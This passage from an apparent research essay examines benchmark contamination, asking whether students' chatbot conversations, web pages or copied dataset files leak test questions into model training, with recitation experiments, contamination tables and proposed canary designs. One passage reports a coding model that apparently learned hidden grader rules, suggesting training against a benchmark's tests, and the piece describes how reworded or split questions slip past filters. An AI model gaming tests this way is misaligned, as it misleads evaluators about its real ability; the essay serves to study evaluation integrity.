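Web pages and students' chats are the hardest to tell apart, because popular questions are common in both. Dataset files are easier to recognise because some contain a canary string, a long random code that developers can search for when they clean their data and that no student would paste into a chat. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce such a string. But blog posts about AI testing also quote these strings, and Google removes benchmark material by other methods, so a model could reproduce the string without having been trained on the questions.

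Some training sets already contain so many synthetic questions that pupils' chats would add little practice material. The training data for *K2-Horizon*, for example, includes worked reasoning for 250 million maths problems and another 259 million synthesized programming tasks. Synthetic data can also contain real test items, because the model that writes the questions may have memorised some. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found benchmark questions in data generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A question could therefore pass from a chat log into one model and from there into another company's training set.

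The best evidence of deliberate tuning comes from programming agents. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares results on 89 coding tasks with results on versions that have slightly different requirements or starting code. On the changed versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so the drops alone are weak evidence of tuning.

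Kimi K3.1 Pro also seemed to have learned rules that weren't in its instructions. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges, but a hidden test checks for them. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. An automatic judge found apparent cases like this in 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for the previous Kimi model. A user who pastes in the task can't supply rules that only the grader contains, so the model probably learned them from the benchmark's files or by training against its tests.

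A model with web access can also raise its score by finding the answers during the test, even if nothing leaked into its training data. Angulo and colleagues treat this as a separate type of contamination, which researchers have to look for in the record of each run.

### A base model that recites whole tests

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. It gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then switched off the signals that normally end a reply, so the model kept writing until it reached a length limit. A base model tends to continue in the same format, so after its answer it usually produces more questions, which an uncontaminated model has to invent.

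The researchers compared these extra questions with the rest of the test, leaving out anything the model had been shown. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, along with every option or passage and the correct answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no rewording. For HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program didn't count.

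| Benchmark | Origin | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Written for models | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% |
| OpenBookQA | Written for models | 85.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K | Written for models | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| GPQA (main set) | Written for models | 34.6% | 0% | 0% |
| MBPP | Written for models | 9.2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| MMLU | Exams and courses | 6.9% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
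| AGIEval (English) | Exams | 3.8% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science tests | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | School contests | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HellaSwag | Written for models | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If students' chats were the main source of leaked questions, the exam-based benchmarks MMLU and AGIEval should be among those ERNIE recited most. Instead, the top five were all written to test models. HellaSwag was also written to test models, yet ERNIE recited none of it, so the origin of the questions doesn't explain the ranking. The ranking depends more on which files got into the training data.

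The recited text supports this. After answering one OpenBookQA question, ERNIE wrote out the next ones in the test set's order, and 14 of the following 15 matched completely. The first two have the ID numbers 1129 and 880, so going through the questions by number would not produce that order. After a GSM8K problem, ERNIE produced the next problems with the benchmark's worked solutions.

HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's questions, but its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% of them together with the HumanEval+ solution. MiMo, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, showed the same pattern. Both models had evidently learned the questions with the original HumanEval solutions.

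A copied file in the pre-training data is a much simpler explanation for the recitations than a tester pasting the whole file, answers included, into a chatbot, though that is possible in principle. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes the released weights as coming from the end of pre-training, before any later stage, so chats used only in post-training can't have affected them. The recitations don't show whether someone included the file on purpose.

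Some matches occur without a leak. WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, such as "easier" and "harder", and have opposite answers, so a model can work out one sentence from the other. All four models "recited" between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, including two that recited very little else.

### What recitation can't detect

The MMLU figure of 6.9% might have been higher if the researchers had let the models write more. They allowed only 256 tokens after each MMLU question, compared with 2,048 for GSM8K, which left little room for further questions. MBPP had the same limit, and ERNIE recited 25.4% of its questions when the answers didn't have to match. On MBPP+, which reuses many of those questions but had a limit of 1,024 tokens, it recited 44.7%. Even 6.9% of MMLU is about 970 questions, more than HumanEval and OpenBookQA combined.

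The limit can't explain AGIEval's 3.8%, since the models could write 2,688 tokens there. MATH-500 is a selection from the larger MATH test, so a model that had learned the full file would often continue with problems outside the selection and get no credit for them. That would lower MATH-500's count, though probably not to zero.

The method's main weakness for chat logs is that it relies on the order of the questions. A model continues with the next test question because that question came next in its training data. If it learned the baker problem from a pupil's chat, the problem was followed by "explain every step". The model might have memorized the answer and still never reproduce the problem in this experiment. The method also wouldn't count a pupil's reworded version as a match.

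Other detection methods have similar limitations. One compares how well a model predicts a test's questions in their published order and in shuffled orders. *Excess Separability* notes that this can detect a copied file but not questions that entered the training data one at a time. According to *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), most methods assume that the training data contains the test in its original form.

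Song and colleagues tried to detect whether models had memorized scattered or reworded copies of test questions. They had one instance of a model pass on a question in full, or several instances each pass on a damaged version, and another instance answered from what it received. The damaged versions shouldn't lead to better answers than the full question, but for several models they did. They suspect that the fragments triggered memories of the test. However, input from several instances may also be more useful than input from one, and the experiment used only 100 questions. Even if the models had memorized the test, the method can't identify where the copies came from.

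### How much is on the web already

A chat log matters less if the same questions are already on the web. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* tracks which benchmark questions are by searching Common Crawl, a series of free web snapshots that many developers use for training. The table shows the share of each benchmark flagged as contaminated in six snapshots from 2025 and in DCLM-baseline, a filtered web dataset for training models.

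| Benchmark | Six 2025 snapshots | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.0–13.5% | 28.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.1–11.9% | 34.1% |
| AGIEval | 2.7–9.4% | 3.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 12.2–30.2% | 15.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3–40.0% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 0.6–8.2% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.7–74.2% | 0.4% |
| GPQA | 0.7–2.7% | 0% |
| HumanEval | 0–0.6% | 0% |
| HellaSwag | 0–0.1% | 0% |

Here exam questions do tend to be more exposed, except for OpenBookQA. MMLU's share stays fairly steady across snapshots, as it would if its questions were spread over many pages. GSM8K's share jumped from 0.7% to 74.2% and then fell to 7.3%, most likely because a page or two contained most of the test. MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K, jumped to 72.8% in the same snapshot as GSM8K.

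The web alone could cause exam questions to leak more than most others, which is the same pattern we would expect from chat logs. A single web snapshot contains about as much of MMLU as LMSYS-Chat-1M does. If the chats and the web pages contain the same popular questions, training on the chats adds copies of those questions but few new ones.

Hardly any of HumanEval turned up in the snapshots, but ERNIE reproduced nearly all of it, so ordinary web pages are an unlikely source. Code collections are a more likely source. Yang and colleagues found between 8% and 18% of HumanEval in large training sets such as StarCoder-Data, which consists of public code.

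### ChatGPT before and after a test

Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, looked for contamination from chats soon after they took place. In December 2022, another team had published a test of ChatGPT on stance detection, which is judging whether a text is for or against something. The test used tweets about subjects such as Hillary Clinton and abortion. OpenAI updated ChatGPT several times over the following weeks, so Aiyappa and colleagues put the same questions to newer versions.

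On 860 tweets from the SemEval 2016 dataset, the January 30 version scored 12.5 points higher on average than the original, and the February 13 version scored 6.1 points higher. The score is micro-F, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts both wrong labels and missed ones.

One would expect this if OpenAI had trained on the first team's chats, but two details don't fit well. The first team had also tested ChatGPT on a second set of tweets, P-Stance, and the February version scored only 0.7 points higher on it than the original. The SemEval score also fell between January and February, although the tweets had had more time to enter the training data.

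The model might have improved, as Aiyappa and colleagues acknowledge. They couldn't repeat the January test because OpenAI had withdrawn that version of the model. They also collected the answers differently. In January they entered tweets by hand, about 40 an hour, and put many into the same conversation, where earlier tweets could influence later answers. In February, software opened a new conversation for each tweet. They had only one answer per tweet, so they couldn't estimate how much the scores varied by chance.

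Their test also lacked a control group, such as similar tweets that nobody had given to ChatGPT. If scores had risen only on the submitted tweets, the chats would have been the likely cause. An equal rise on both sets would have meant that the model had improved in general.

### Why filters miss pasted questions

Developers can reduce contamination from any source by filtering out known test questions, but filters work better on copied files than on chats. Lambert and colleagues flag a test question if more than half of it matches training data in runs of eight tokens. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a cybersecurity model, describes the same threshold, followed by a search for texts with similar meanings.

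Students often paste only part of a question into a chatbot. Suppose an exam question has 17 words and four options of ten words each, which makes 61 words with the letters A to D. If a student leaves out the options, at most 17 of the 61 words match, or 28%, and the rule misses it. The chatbot's reply may still contain the correct answer.

Instructions before or after the question don't affect this rule, but comments inside the question can. A pupil might write, "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each (so 72?) and sells 50 rolls before noon (are they gone?). How many rolls are left?" The comments split the 20 original words into runs of nine, six and five. Only the first run is long enough to count, so 45% of the problem matches and the problem stays in the training data. A filter that measures overlap as a share of the whole conversation would also miss a question followed by a long discussion.

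Yang and colleagues showed that translating or rewording a question also gets it past such filters. Angulo and colleagues note that training on reworded test questions brought a model with 13 billion parameters up to GPT-4's level. Searching by meaning can help, but Spiesberger and colleagues warn that standard methods still miss questions with the same content in different words.

Text filters miss photographed worksheets too. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of six developers' privacy policies, reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all say they may train on images users upload.

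Some of these gaps also affect copied files, which can contain translations. But copied files usually keep the benchmark's wording, so careful filtering should remove most of them. Chats may then account for a larger share of the leaked questions that remain.

### Entering new questions on purpose

Researchers could isolate the effect of chat logs with an experiment. They would write a few thousand new questions, divide them at random, paste one half into a consumer chatbot with training on chats enabled, and keep the other half secret. When the company released a new model, they would compare its scores on the two halves. Because the division was random, a clear difference could only come from the chats. *Excess Separability* describes random division as the only exact way to get a fair comparison.

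A third group of questions, pasted into chats with training switched off, would show whether the setting makes a difference. A fourth group could go on a public web page. The researchers could also change the details of a problem for each route, so that the baker fills 6 trays in the chats and 7 on the web page. A model that later completed the problem with 7 trays would have learned it from the page.

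Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, used a similar method on live websites. They set up 20 sites that gave each visiting program different details, then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. The details in each chatbot's answers showed which program had supplied that chatbot. This worked for information that chatbots look up while answering. Such information appears quickly and often word for word, but training takes months and leaves fainter traces.

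The main obstacle is volume. Under the shares assumed earlier (1% of chats selected, half of those surviving the filters), researchers would need to paste in a question 200 times to get one expected training copy, or make 200,000 entries for 1,000 questions. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes an automated study of consumer chatbots that capped its queries at 150 every three hours. At that rate, one account would need more than five months to make all the entries. The company's terms might also forbid the automation, and its filters might remove the duplicates.

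Even then, the result could be unclear. Suppose a model can solve 60% of such questions and has memorized the answers to a tenth of those in the chats it was trained on. Its score on that half of the questions would rise by 4 points, but with 1,000 questions in each half, the margin of error for the difference between the halves is about 4.3 points. Questions about invented facts would make memorization easier to detect, because a model that wasn't trained on them would almost never answer correctly.

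The closest published design is in Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026). *Behavioral Canaries* proposes a way to check whether a company has used customers' private documents in reinforcement learning. Because reinforcement learning changes a model's style more than its memory for facts, the method plants a stylistic habit. Documents with a rare marker come with feedback that favours an unusual style of answer, such as one with a particular row of emojis. If the company trains on the documents, later models should be slightly more likely to answer in that style when they see the marker.

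The researchers tried this on 100 models that they had trained themselves, half of them with the documents. The test identified 67% of those models and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. The planted conversations made up 1% of the training data, which could be only a few hundred conversations in a small training set. But they would enter a company's training set only if the company selected them from a vastly larger pool.

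No one appears to have published an experiment of this kind on a live consumer chatbot, with or without benchmark questions. When a model's training data is public, researchers can search it directly. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) searched the pre-training data of the open model StarCoder for material from 83 software engineering benchmarks, and people confirmed the matches. Outsiders can't search the logs of the most popular chatbots this way because they don't have access to them.

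Anthropic's change of policy on consumer chats in autumn 2025 may provide a natural experiment. Researchers could test whether its later models show more memorization of popular practice questions than its earlier ones, using another company's models to control for general progress. But newer models also differ in their web data and training methods, so the comparison would be rough.

Chatbot companies could get a much clearer answer. They could take a set of popular practice questions, pick half of them at random and remove every chat that contains any question from that half. They could then train a model on the remaining chats and compare its scores on the two halves. This would require no fake accounts, and they could run it on a small model first.
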